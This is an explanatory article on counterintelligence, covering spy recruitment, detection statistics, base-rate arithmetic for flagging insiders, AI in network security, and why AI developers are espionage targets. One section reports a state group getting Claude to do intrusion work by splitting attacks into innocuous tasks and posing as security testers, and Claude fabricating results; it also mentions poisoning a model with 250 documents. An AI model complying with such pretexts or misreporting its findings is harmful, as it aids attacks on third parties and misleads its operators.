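# How artificial intelligence is changing counterintelligence, and why AI companies have become targets

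## What counterintelligence does and how human spying works

Counterintelligence is the work of detecting, preventing and exploiting spying by foreign governments or other rivals. Governments do most of it, but companies do some too, especially those whose technology a foreign state wants. The central problem is an old one in which a person with legitimate access to a secret gives it to someone who should not have it, and both take care to look ordinary. Artificial intelligence (AI) gives new tools to spies and to the people hunting them, and AI developers have become targets, but spies still recruit people much as they did in the Cold War.

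Baker (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence*, uses the definition of counterintelligence in Executive Order 12333, which governs US intelligence agencies. It covers information and activities meant to "identify, deceive, exploit, disrupt, or protect against" international terrorism and spying, sabotage and assassination on behalf of foreign powers. This definition suits an agency that acts, such as the FBI, where Baker was general counsel. Ehrman (2024), a retired CIA analyst, puts study first in *What Are We Talking About Now, When We Talk About Counterintelligence?*, defining counterintelligence as learning how foreign intelligence services are organised and behave, then using that knowledge.

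Counterintelligence targets a rival's spies, while intelligence collection seeks a rival's secrets in general, such as missile designs or negotiating positions. The two overlap, because the best way to learn whom a foreign service has recruited is to recruit somebody inside that service. Ordinary security measures, such as locks, badges and background checks, apply to everyone and require no theory of who the adversary is. Cyber defence keeps intruders out of computers and networks, but it helps less when the person copying the file has a valid password.

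The gap between security and counterintelligence has let some spies go undetected. Herbig and Wiskoff (2002), in *Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947-2001*, found at least six Americans who were already spying when they went through security screening and kept their clearances. Screening is designed to look for debts, heavy drinking and divided loyalties, not espionage in progress.

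### How an officer gains a source

Human intelligence, or HUMINT, is secret information that comes through people rather than from intercepted signals, images or hacked computers. An intelligence officer is employed by an intelligence service and usually works under cover, with an ordinary job or identity such as diplomat or consultant. The officer's human source is the person who secretly passes the information. (Intelligence services call this person an "agent", which in AI means a piece of software.) A source who misuses legitimate access to an organisation is also an insider, though many insiders steal without an intelligence officer's involvement.

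In *Espionage in Our AI Future*, Mulligan (2026), a former CIA officer, lists the usual five stages of human spying: spot, assess, develop, recruit, and handle.

Spotting means finding people who have access to something valuable. An officer can do much of it by reading conference programmes and professional profiles, without the candidate noticing. Any traces come from the officer's own activity, such as searches and repeated attendance at certain events. Assessing means finding out what the candidate can actually access, and whether debts, grievances or beliefs might motivate them to spy. That takes conversation, so the candidate may remember oddly specific questions.

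Development is the slow stage, in which the officer builds a friendship or a business relationship through meals, favours and perhaps small paid tasks that involve no secrets. Messages, calendar entries and restaurant bills accumulate. This is a good moment for the defender, because the candidate has probably done nothing wrong yet and can report the contact without confessing to anything.

Recruitment is the point at which the officer asks for secret help, openly or gradually. Anyone who refuses becomes a witness to the approach. Officers usually pay the sources who agree, and Taylor and Snow (1997), in *Cold War Spies*, explain that services teach them to bring money in early because cash and a signed receipt look like a contract, and because a source who acts from belief or revenge is harder to control.

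Handling can then go on for years. The source collects material, passes it on and takes new instructions. Each step that somebody could observe is an operational act. In a brush pass, two people exchange an item as they walk past each other. In a dead drop, one leaves it at an agreed place for the other to collect later. Handling leaves the most traces, in document logs, travel records, camera footage and spending. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who sold secrets to Moscow, earned $62,000 a year but paid $540,000 in cash for a house. According to Mulligan, an officer whom the local service sees in an operational act can expect expulsion at best, and the source can expect prison or worse.

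Many spies skip the early stages because they volunteer. *Espionage by the Numbers*, Fischer's analysis for the Defense Security Service, covers 148 Americans arrested for espionage between 1945 and 1998. Some 62% had volunteered, family or friends had drawn in another 24 people, and foreign services had approached only 29 first. Volunteers are easier to catch. The authorities stopped almost 40% of them before they passed anything, compared with 7% of recruits. A volunteer has to make the first contact alone, often by calling an embassy whose phones the FBI may be monitoring, whereas a recruit has professional help from the start.

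### Why people do it

Intelligence officers sum up the motives for spying as MICE, for money, ideology, compromise and ego. Among the 139 American spies in Taylor and Snow's data, money was the main motive in 55.4% of cases and ideology in 23.7%. William Bell, who sold radar and other technology from Hughes Aircraft to Polish intelligence, said after his arrest that his handler "had found a fool who needed money."

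Compromise, the blackmail familiar from spy fiction, accounts for four of those 139 cases. In Fischer's figures, coercion played a part for six of the 30 people whom foreign services recruited directly and for none of the volunteers, so it is rare overall but less rare when a professional service picks the target. Ego covers people who wanted recognition or thrills, or who wanted to live like a character in a spy novel. William Kampiles, a junior CIA employee whom the agency had passed over for a job as a case officer, sold a classified document to the Soviets, hoping to prove his talent as a double agent.

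Resentment doesn't fit the acronym well, but it is an important motive. Taylor and Snow count it as the main motive in only 2.9% of cases. Fischer recorded every significant motive, not just the main one, and found disgruntlement or revenge in 36% of volunteers.

Americans' motives for spying have also shifted. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans* (Herbig, 2017) reports that money was a motive for 28% of those who began after 1990, down from 45% in the 1980s. Divided loyalties were a motive for 22% of the later group, and two-thirds of that group received no payment. Mulligan expects another change with people who work on AI, because some of them worry about the dangers of what they are building. An intelligence officer could appeal to that worry where an appeal to patriotism would fail.

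None of this is enough to predict who will spy. Herbig and Wiskoff found that 80% of known spies had at least one recognised warning sign, such as heavy drinking or debt, and a quarter had recently been through a personal crisis. They also point out that many employees with security clearances have the same troubles and never spy.

### The defender's tasks, and who carries them out

Counterintelligence starts with deciding what to protect. Baker recommends a "heat map" of valuable assets that records how exposed each one is, because no free country can defend everything. Ehrman thinks the US national strategy for 2020–22 failed at this step because it put universities, industry, technology and the military under protection without ranking them or the threats to them.

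The next task is noticing approaches, the first contacts by which someone sounds out a possible source. This depends mostly on employees who recognise an approach and report it. When nobody has reported anything, counterintelligence staff try to detect intelligence officers and insiders by searching for traces of operational acts and misused access.

Either produces a lead that investigators have to test, because an unexplained trip or a sudden windfall usually has an innocent cause. Testing is slow even when the suspicion is right. The FBI identified Ames in March 1993 but needed until February 1994 to build a case for trial.

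The service then has to decide how to use what it knows. Prosecution is the most visible choice, but Baker lists others: expelling a diplomat, exposing an operation in public, supporting sanctions, warning the intended victim, or persuading a source to become a double agent, who secretly works against the service that recruited them. Ehrman believed for 30 years that double agents gave away more than they brought in, but changed his mind after studying cases in which the CIA was often the victim.

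The FBI leads counterintelligence inside the United States. It can tap phones, search property, run undercover operations and make arrests, under rules that Congress and the Justice Department tightened after abuses such as the investigation of Martin Luther King Jr. The CIA works mainly abroad, where it recruits sources inside foreign intelligence services and checks that its own sources are genuine. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency runs background investigations for security clearances and oversees contractors that hold classified material.

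Britain divides the job differently. MI5, the domestic security service, leads on counterintelligence but has no power of arrest, so police make the arrests and state prosecutors take the case to court. The Crown Prosecution Service worked with the Metropolitan Police's Counter Terrorism Command to build its case against a group that spied on journalists and exiles opposed to the Russian government.

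A private company has none of these powers. It can check the people it hires, restrict access, log activity on its own systems, question staff, dismiss them, sue them and call the authorities, all within employment and privacy laws that vary a lot between countries. It cannot tap an employee's home phone, search a house or demand records from a bank, and US federal law bars most private employers from giving lie-detector tests. At firms with government contracts, an employee who suspects something normally tells the security manager, who passes it to a government investigator (ClearanceJobs, 2021). Firms without such contracts have been able to turn to federal criminal law since the Economic Espionage Act of 1996 made industrial espionage a federal crime, though Ehrman notes that the first trial under it came only in 2009.

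### How spies have been caught

Most of what outsiders know about human spying comes from studies of American cases, especially the series from the Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC), which the Pentagon set up in 1986 after John Walker's spy ring in the Navy was exposed. These studies cover only spies who were caught and whose cases became public. As Herbig and Wiskoff note, that leaves out spies whose cases remain classified, spies the government identified but chose not to prosecute, and spies nobody has identified. PERSEREC also counts only American citizens. The Cato Institute, which included foreigners and the theft of commercial secrets, identified 1,485 people who spied on US soil between 1990 and 2019.

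Some of the biggest breaks in counterintelligence came from people working for the other side. In 1945 Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, defected with code material that helped American codebreakers read wartime Soviet cables. The cables contained cover names for some 350 cooperating Americans and led investigators to the atomic spy Klaus Fuchs, and Fuchs led them to Julius and Ethel Rosenberg. Half a century later a Russian source gave US officers details of the "illegals", Russian officers who lived in America under false identities. By Ehrman's account, the operation against them ran for more than a decade and ended with the arrest of every illegal in the country.

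Family and colleagues supplied other leads, often late. Walker had sold Navy codes for 17 years by the time his former wife, after years of silence, reported him to the FBI. Herbig and Wiskoff found that co-workers' reports led to some arrests, and that reluctance to report allowed other spies to continue. That reluctance persists. Ehrman cites an Air Force inquiry into the airman accused of leaking secret documents on the chat service Discord, which found that people in his chain of command had known of worrying behaviour and had not reported it.

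The value of technical surveillance is harder to judge. Since 1978, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act has allowed a special court to authorise wiretaps on suspected spies in secret. Taylor and Snow give the law much of the credit for the wave of arrests in the 1980s. They calculate that 23% of the spies caught before 1978 were caught on their first attempt at spying, compared with 38% of those caught afterwards. But prosecution policy changed in the same years, and Herbig points to an influx of young enlisted volunteers in the 1980s who were bad at spying. Her figures at least partly support this explanation, because the share caught on their first attempt fell after 1990, even though the court was still in place.

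Spies' own blunders helped investigators throughout. One man told a stranger in a bar that he had secrets to sell, and the stranger was an off-duty policeman. Another threw a package of classified papers over the wall of the Soviet embassy, where the staff took it for a bomb and called the fire department. After 1976, at least 16 people who offered their services to the Soviet embassy ended up dealing with the FBI. Taylor and Snow were amazed by the incompetence and inferred that a careful spy might be very hard to catch.

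How often each route led to an arrest is difficult to say, since, as Herbig notes, public sources are often deliberately vague about it. How long the spying lasted is better documented. Herbig's figures for 209 Americans, grouped by when they began, are these:

| Length of spying | Began 1947–79 (68 people) | Began 1980–89 (74 people) | Began 1990–2015 (67 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped before passing anything | 9% | 39% | 28% |
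| Less than 1 year | 20% | 13% | 21% |
| 1 to 4.9 years | 34% | 22% | 33% |
| 5 years or more | 37% | 26% | 18% |

Some of the decline in long spying careers, which Herbig calls heartening, may be an illusion. The data end in 2015, so someone who started in 2012 could not have reached five years. The data also omit anyone who was never caught, however long that person spied. Long-running spies tend to be discovered late, and some who began in earlier periods came to light only after 2008.

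European cases give similar reasons for caution. The Swedish Security Service's *Life imprisonment for gross espionage* (2023) reports that two men were convicted after spying for Russian military intelligence for ten years. Fitzwilliam's *Europe is split over how to thwart Putin’s spies* (2024) reports that Viacheslav Morozov, a professor of political theory in Estonia, had worked for Moscow for 14 years. When Jonsson began analysing a decade of European convictions for *Espionage by Europeans* (2024), little was known about how the spies had been caught.

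## Why software finds network intrusions more easily than human spies

AI has already changed how attackers break into computer networks and how defenders look for them. Better models will help only a little in finding human spies, because they don't remove the main obstacles. There are far fewer known spies than network intrusions to learn from, and the data that software would need is often missing. Spies are also so rare that even an accurate system would flag many innocent people for each spy it found.

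### AI on both sides of an intrusion

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to break into other organisations' networks. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes roughly 30 targets, including technology corporations, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group got into a handful of them.

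People chose the targets, and the group's software split each attack into small technical jobs, such as scanning a network or testing a password. It gave these jobs to copies of Claude working as AI agents, systems that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision. Each job looked legitimate by itself, and the operators told Claude they worked for cybersecurity firms and were testing defences. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one typical sequence, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness and writing code to exploit it. A person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result and approving the attack. At one technology company, Claude also searched the databases, picked out proprietary information and sorted it by intelligence value.

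Claude also made things up, reporting passwords that did not work and presenting public information as a discovery, so the operators had to check its results. At the campaign's peak, the software sent several requests a second, faster than any human hacker could, and the sustained activity eventually triggered detection. Anthropic's investigators needed ten days to map the operation, using Claude to get through the data. A human source who reads one extra document a week leaves far less evidence.

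Kutscher (2026), vice-president of Mandiant, the Google business that investigates break-ins around the world, wrote in *M-Trends 2026* that the vast majority of successful intrusions in 2025 still came from ordinary human and systemic failures. But the campaign's method spread quickly. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, found criminals, lone activists and state services all working in much the same way. One Russian-speaking operator, whom Anthropic connects with the espionage group Midnight Blizzard, targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, with a particular interest in military drones. The operator's AI agents checked whether security products recognised the malware and rebuilt it if they did. Defenders had long slowed spies by learning to recognise each new tool, which forced the attacker to write another.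 Anthropic thinks that AI has, at least in theory, shifted that burden to the defenders.

Defenders have had their clearest success in finding software flaws before attackers do. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company and about 50 partners used a model called Claude Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 serious flaws within weeks. Anthropic also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects. Reviewers, nearly all from six independent security firms, checked 1,752 of the flaws the model had rated serious. They found 90.6% were real, though only 62.4% were as serious as the model had estimated.

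Repairs went much more slowly. By late May, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported, and some had asked the company to slow down. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Schneier (2026) thought there was "something fishy" about so few patches, complained that Anthropic was withholding details and denied that Mythos was better at this work than other models. The delay was partly because many of the reports were still within the usual 90-day disclosure period. Schneier still accepts that the model is finding many flaws, some of them dangerous.

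Sorting alerts has been harder to automate. Monitoring software raises an alert when it detects suspicious network activity, and an analyst decides whether to close the alert or investigate further. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) describes tests in which Claude 4.5 Sonnet judged 96 of 100 alerts correctly and GPT-5 judged 34 of another 35 correctly. Both sets were small, and the second included only five real attacks, one of which GPT-5 missed.

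Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, set a more realistic task, in which the AI agent had to decide for itself which records to search. They used 1,247 alerts, 225 of them caused by an attack. Across five common ways of organising its work, the agent missed between 40.4% and 70.2% of the attack alerts. Often it searched for related activity, found none and closed the alert, although an empty result doesn't prove there was no such activity. Having the agent check its own answer made things worse. One such method corrected 25 wrong verdicts but changed 132 right ones to wrong.

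Tsegai and colleagues then built a system in which one AI agent proposes a verdict, another challenges it and a third decides, requiring stronger evidence to close an alert than to pass it on. It missed 3.1%. A less careful filter can be dangerous even if it saves a lot of time. In simulations for *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), an AI filter closed about 90% of the false alerts, but also between 21 and 31 of the 59 alerts that contained evidence of a real attack.

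### Five differences

Networks log much of their own activity, including logins, file requests and connections, with the time and the name of a machine. Tsegai and colleagues could therefore replay four days of recorded activity and let AI agents search it. An outside intruder also has to do things that ordinary users rarely do, such as scanning for other computers.

A human source may do nothing unusual on the network. The other evidence may be a grudge, a dinner or an envelope, none of which appears in any log. Any records that exist are split among the employer, banks, airlines and governments, and nearly all of this data records innocent behavior. Mulligan gives the example of paper cups, which people in every city drop on the ground every day. Very occasionally, an intelligence officer drops one to leave a message for a source, and Mulligan doubts that any surveillance system could tell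 that cup from the others.

Software that learns from examples needs many confirmed past cases, and network defenders have many. Anthropic alone studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and used the results to improve its detectors. Mandiant's investigators spent more than 500,000 hours on incidents in 2025. Defenders can also create examples by attacking their own networks, and they can label each event correctly because they know what they did.

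The 209 Americans in Herbig's data spied in different jobs and for different countries, and the earliest of them never used a computer. Nobody can produce more real cases on demand, and employees asked to act out a theft will not have a real spy's motives or fears. Software trained only on spies who were caught may learn to recognise only the careless ones. The employees labelled innocent in the training data may also include an undetected spy.

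Someone who doubts a reported software flaw can try to reproduce it, which usually shows whether the flaw is real. This let reviewers check 1,752 of Mythos's findings within weeks. An analyst who suspects a break-in can examine the affected computer to find out whether the alert was right.

Suspicion of a person takes much longer to resolve than a suspected network intrusion, as the Ames case showed. Many suspicions are never resolved, because an investigation that finds nothing is consistent with both an innocent employee and a careful spy. As a result, the people who run the software can't tell whether last year's adjustment made it better or worse.

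Companies encounter real network intrusions more often than spies, though the difference is smaller than one might expect because most cyber alerts are false too. Tsegai and colleagues write that analysts handle tens of thousands of alerts a day, and that a negligible fraction are confirmed break-ins. The Hacker News' *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026) reports that alerts connected with companies' use of AI rose by 685% between February and June 2026, and that about 94.1% were noise and 5.8% were genuine risks. Still, a large security team sees enough real attacks to stay in practice and keep its software up to date, while a company with a few thousand staff might go for decades without employing a spy.

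A false cyber alert wastes an analyst's time and may take a computer out of service for an afternoon. Dismissing an alert about a real attack is usually worse, so defenders can set their software to raise alerts on weak evidence. A false alert about a person can lead to a secret investigation, a lost security clearance or the end of a career, and colleagues who hear of it may hesitate to report anything. Missing a real spy can be ruinous too, so counterintelligence staff cannot safely err in either direction.

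### The arithmetic of rare events

Three numbers determine how far anyone should trust an alert. The base rate is the share of people who really are human sources. The detection rate is the share of those sources whom the software flags, and the false-alert rate is the share of innocent people whom it also flags. From these one can work out precision, the share of alerts that are right:

precision = (base rate × detection rate) / (base rate × detection rate + (1 − base rate) × false-alert rate)

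The top line counts the sources whom the software flags. The bottom line counts everyone it flags, sources and innocent people together.

Suppose a company has 5,000 people, two of whom are human sources (a base rate of 0.04%). Its software detects 90% of sources and falsely flags 1% of everyone else, which would be extraordinarily good for software that looks for spies. On average, it flags 1.8 of the two sources and about 50 of the other 4,998 people. Its precision is 1.8 divided by 51.8, or about 3.5%, so anyone it flags is still almost certainly innocent.

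A higher detection rate would barely help, since catching both sources every time would raise precision only to 3.8%. The false-alert rate matters much more because it applies to nearly everyone in the building. For half the alerts to be right, the software could flag no more than about one innocent person in 2,800.

The successful system that Tsegai and colleagues built has error rates close to these. It caught 96.9% of the attack alerts and, judging by the published scores, wrongly passed on a little over 1% of the harmless ones. About 95% of the alerts it passed on were real attacks, but attacks made up 18% of all alerts in that test. With the same error rates and two sources among 5,000 employees, about 3% of the employees it flagged would be sources.

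An obvious remedy is a second test. Suppose the company has another one with the same error rates, gives it to everyone the first test flagged, and acts only when both tests flag the same person. On average, the second test flags 1% of the 50 innocent people, or 0.5, and 90% of the 1.8 sources, or 1.62. This raises precision to about 76%. Each source's chance of escaping also rises, from 10% to 19%, because a source now escapes by passing either test, but most security managers would gladly accept that.

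This only works if the tests are independent, meaning that an innocent person who fails the first is no more likely than other innocent people to fail the second. Real tests are rarely independent. An engineer with a deadline downloads many files and also works at midnight, so a test for unusual downloads and a test for unusual hours will both flag that engineer for the same harmless reason. If half of the 50 innocent people fail the second test for the same reason they failed the first, 25 remain flagged and precision is only about 6%.

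Tests also become less independent when the people involved talk to each other. An investigator who knows that the software has flagged someone may read guilt into an awkward answer, and an employee who senses suspicion may become nervous and give more awkward answers. A second test is most useful when it draws on a different kind of evidence and the person running it doesn't know the first result.

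### Lie detection

Governments faced the same arithmetic problem with the polygraph long before AI. The machine records physical responses such as changes in heart rate while an examiner asks questions, and the examiner uses the charts to judge whether the person is lying. Fear of being caught in a lie can speed up the heart, but so can fear of being wrongly accused. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) reviewed the research, mainly to judge whether US agencies should use polygraphs to screen staff for spies.

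The National Research Council committee based its estimates of polygraph accuracy on 57 studies. All of them tested people about specific incidents, typically mock crimes in a laboratory, and only four also included the kind of general questions used in screening. The committee concluded that the polygraph could tell lies from truth about a specific incident at rates "well above chance, though well below perfection" among people who had not trained to beat it, but it called the evidence overall "scanty and scientifically weak".

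Screening is harder than asking about a specific incident because the questions have to be vague. Honest employees who are asked whether they have ever revealed classified information to an unauthorised person may remember a careless remark and wonder whether it counts. They may then think they are lying when they are telling the truth.

The committee imagined testing 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, with a polygraph more accurate than the research supported. If an agency set the test to catch most of the spies, it would catch eight, but 1,598 loyal employees would also fail, so only about 0.5% of those who failed would be spies. If the agency set the test to spare loyal employees, only 39 of them would fail, but eight of the ten spies would pass. The committee called this an unacceptable choice and advised agencies not to rely on the polygraph to find spies.

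The committee did see other uses for polygraph screening. Some people confess before or during a test, and others may never apply for a job that requires one. Both effects depend on people believing that the machine works, and the committee worried that managers would believe it too and relax their other precautions. The Energy Department, which runs the US nuclear weapons laboratories, kept polygraph screening but cut the programme from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500 in 2006–07, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. Concentrating on the most sensitive posts makes sense because it subjects fewer innocent people to the test and may still cover the spies most worth catching.

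AI has revived hopes for a better lie detector. In *Deception detection based on micro-expression and feature selection methods*, Yuan, Shao and colleagues (2025) trained software to detect deception in videos of people speaking. It tracks facial muscles, gaze and head position, and looks for micro-expressions, which are facial movements that last a fraction of a second. The software scored 98.07% on a set of courtroom clips and 98.23% on a set of laboratory clips. Mulligan cites this result when discussing how an intelligence service might check its own sources, though he expects less impressive results in the field.

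If the figure held up, the software would be a big improvement on the polygraph. With a 2% error rate in both directions, it would flag nearly all of the ten spies in the National Research Council's example, along with about 200 loyal employees, compared with 1,598 for the polygraph. But it would still be a poor way to screen a company. Among 5,000 people, two of them sources, it would flag about 100 innocent people, and only about 2% of those flagged would be sources.

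There are good reasons to think the figure would not hold up. *SVC 2026* (Zhu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes both collections. The courtroom one has 121 clips of 56 people, few enough for software to do well by picking up quirks of particular speakers or recordings. Its clips are labelled as lies or truths according to the outcome of the case, so an error by the jury becomes an error in the data. The laboratory collection has 320 clips of 80 people who faced no risk of prison. They described acquaintances they liked or disliked, and lied about their feelings when told to.

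Software for detecting lies tends to do much worse on unfamiliar material. The model in *DecepGPT* (2026) got 87.8% of courtroom clips right, but averaged only 60.1% on collections kept out of its training. In 2026, 18 teams entered a contest that Zhu and colleagues ran on this problem. The winner reached 71.35%. The next two teams reached about 57%, not much better than tossing a coin, and their other scores suggest that their software gave nearly every clip the same verdict.

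These are the consequences for the company of 5,000 with two sources, assuming that the software is as likely to misjudge a liar as an honest person:

| Accuracy | Where the software achieved it | Innocent people flagged | Sources flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | Two standard collections of clips, 2025 | 100 | 2.0 | 1.9% |
| 71% | Unfamiliar material, contest winner, 2026 | 1,430 | 1.4 | 0.1% |
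| 60% | Unfamiliar collections, average, 2026 | 1,990 | 1.2 | 0.06% |

The theory behind micro-expressions is also weaker than their fame suggests. *Four Misconceptions About Nonverbal Communication* traces the idea to researchers who watched slowed-down recordings of psychotherapy patients and interpreted brief facial expressions as suppressed feelings. The link with lying comes largely from a well-known experiment in which nursing students watched either a pleasant film or one of amputations and burns, and had to hide their reactions to the gory one. Micro-expressions were brought in afterwards to explain the results.

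### Where the contrast is weaker

Network intruders are harder to detect when they aren't in a hurry. Across Mandiant's investigations in 2025, the median intrusion went unnoticed for 14 days. The median was 122 days both for cyber espionage and for North Korean IT workers, who get hired under false identities and so are given passwords. Intruders using an espionage backdoor called BRICKSTORM stayed hidden for nearly 400 days. They put it on network equipment that has little storage and can't run ordinary security software. By the time anyone noticed, companies that delete their logs after 90 days had no record of how the intruder got in. Victims found the first evidence themselves in only 52% of all the investigations.

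Those delays are short compared with human spying, which often goes on for years, but they suggest that patience helps both spies and network intruders avoid detection. An intruder who uses stolen passwords and takes a little data at a time is hard for software to detect for the same reason a dishonest employee is: both look much like ordinary users.

Human sources are now easier for software to detect than Ames was. Most secrets are stored on computers, so a source usually has to search for, open and copy files on a system that keeps records, and workplace monitoring can detect this. Even an intelligence officer who avoids computers walks past cameras and usually carries a phone. These traces give investigators leads, but they do not solve the base-rate problem.

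A precision of 3.5% can still be useful, depending on how the company follows up. The 52 people whom the imaginary company flagged are about 87 times as likely as the average employee to be sources. If an analyst spends 20 minutes on each, checking the unusual downloads against project schedules and travel plans, the whole list takes a little over two working days, and the analyst can clear most of the innocent people without their knowing they were flagged. If the company questions all 52 or suspends their access, it does a lot of damage to find 1.8 sources. Security teams accept a similar precision in cyber alerts because the first check is quick and harms nobody.

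The National Research Council made the same point by comparing polygraph screening to medical screening. Doctors screen healthy people with imperfect tests, but they seldom screen for very rare conditions, and when they do, they have a much more accurate test or a better one to follow up with. The polygraph had no such follow-up. The committee therefore advised that if agencies used the polygraph at all, they should treat a failed test as a reason to investigate and never as grounds for action against an employee.

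The other way to make alerts more trustworthy is to search among fewer people. Mulligan observes that a security service can't investigate every dropped paper cup, but it can investigate every one dropped by a suspected intelligence officer. A company can similarly limit its search to people with access to its most valuable files. Suppose only 100 of the 5,000 employees can copy those files, and a tip gives good reason to think one of them is a source. The base rate among those 100 is 1%, and about 48% of the software's alerts would be correct, with the same error rates as before. The company first has to know which files matter most and who can reach them.

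## Deciding what to protect: why AI developers have become targets

Private companies now hold secrets that governments would once have kept. In the Cold War, most of America's sensitive technology sat in government laboratories, on military bases or with a fairly small group of defence contractors. In *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*, testimony to the House Intelligence Committee, Feith argues that foreign spies have every reason to follow the technology to AI developers, chip factories, cloud providers and start-ups. Soviet intelligence got into the atomic bomb project even though it was hidden in the New Mexico desert. AI companies are less isolated, because their staff travel, change jobs, publish papers and work with outside contractors.

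The US government treats the most capable AI systems as a matter of national security, although it builds none of them. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum directed agencies to help willing AI companies protect their technology, including by vetting staff, according to *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (2026), an account of a New York Times investigation by the Indian news agency IANS. A month later, former officials told Congress that the effort was too small. Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) quotes one of them, Frank Cilluffo, who thinks China's Ministry of State Security is now "looking at frontier model companies", meaning the developers of the most capable models.

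Lohn, who leads research on AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University, thinks that China had only limited reasons to steal AI until recently (*Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, 2026). Lohn sees two changes. The best models now give a real advantage in hacking. And when Lohn testified in April, Anthropic was keeping Mythos, its model for finding software flaws, from the public, so a foreign service that wanted to test it would have had to steal it. Anthropic's list of unfixed flaws is also worth stealing, since each flaw is a possible way into somebody's computer.

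China's incentives to steal American models are still mixed. Lohn says American firms are racing to build the most capable systems regardless of expense, while Chinese firms try to reach as many users as possible with cheap models that are good enough. Beijing blocks American AI services and promotes Chinese chips even when that means shortages. It also has reason to distrust a stolen model, because the developer could have planted hidden behaviour in it. Lohn cites research in which 250 documents in the training data were enough to do this.

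### What there is to steal

In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Toner (2026) divides an AI developer's secrets into two groups, the models and the algorithms, data and hardware that go into them. Toner heads the Georgetown centre where Lohn works and used to sit on OpenAI's board.

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. For a leading model they fill a file of several terabytes, which is hard but possible to smuggle out over a network. Someone who steals them gets a finished model without the research team, the months of work or the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that training cost, and can modify it. But running it takes advanced chips, and the advantage fades. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* puts the average gap between Chinese and American frontier models since 2023 at about seven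 months. At that pace, a Chinese developer that stole the best American model on its release day could expect to build an equally good one on its own about seven months later. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* treats unreleased models as the more valuable target. They are further ahead, and some of them help with AI research itself.

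Training methods take up far less space. Toner writes that a valuable one may be described in just one or a few sentences in an internal document or chat. It might be a change to a model's design or to the order of steps in training, and researchers remember such things when they move to another company. In 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messages and took information of this kind. Research plans are equally compact. They show what a company will try next and what it has tried without success, so a rival can skip an expensive experiment.

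Training data is bulkier, and outside suppliers hold some of it. In April 2026 hackers took four terabytes from Mercor, which provides data to leading American developers. Chip designs keep their value longest but are the hardest for a thief to use, because few companies besides Taiwan's TSMC can make the most advanced chips. Much of the material taken by a former Google engineer, who was convicted in January 2026, concerned the company's AI chips.

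AI companies also know things about government, such as which agencies use their models or what officials intend to do about chip exports. At least one China-aligned group seems to want this kind of information. Otto (2026), in *AI policy circles targeted in China-linked phishing operation*, reports that the group tried to get into the cloud accounts of AI policy experts at American think tanks, universities and law firms. Its emails impersonated officials and an Anthropic employee.

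Nobody has measured how long each of these secrets stays useful, so the times below are rough guesses based on how often developers release models and how long chips take to design.

| Asset | How portable it is | How soon it goes stale | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Several terabytes; needs advanced chips to run | Months to a year | A few engineers, and the data centres that run the model |
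| Training methods | A few sentences | Months, or until someone publishes them | Researchers, including those who have left |
| Research plans and failed experiments | A short document or a conversation | Weeks to months | Research managers and their teams |
| Training data | Terabytes, though parts are useful alone | A year or more | Data teams and outside suppliers |
| Chip designs | Large files; needs a leading-edge factory | Years | Chip designers and manufacturers |
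| Dealings with government | A conversation | When the decision becomes public | Policy, legal and security staff, officials, outside advisers |
| Unpatched software flaws | A short document | When users install the patch | Security researchers and software maintainers |

### Why ideas may be worth more than files

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in what models can do in recent years. He also reported that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 calculations to train, and that public estimates have typically been too high. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, an outside study, found that the computing power needed to reach the same capability falls about sixfold each year.

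If so, what researchers know may be worth more to a spy than any file. This is an inference, since Kaplan was writing about measuring progress, not espionage, but rough arithmetic supports it. At Epoch AI's rate, a rival whose methods are seven months out of date could learn the current ones and reach the same capability with just over a third of the computing power. For a rival a year behind, learning them would cut the computing power needed to a sixth. That sixfold saving is slightly larger than America's lead over China in high-end AI computing capacity. The United States has 74% of that capacity and China has 14%, according to Federal Reserve figures cited by Just Security.

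The arithmetic overstates what a spy would gain, because some of each year's improvement is public anyway and a method that works in one company's system may fail in another's. Kaplan also calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, but that doesn't weaken the inference much. Researchers use computing power to run experiments, so a developer short of chips has the most to gain from learning how someone else's experiments turned out.

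Anthropic seems to value its methods in much the same way. Kaplan's article included the company's loss curve, which tracks how well its models predict text before their later training. Developers rarely publish such curves, but this one shows only how good the models have become, not how Anthropic improved them. A month earlier, Anthropic had reviewed METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), an outside evaluation of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it "could accelerate other AI developers."

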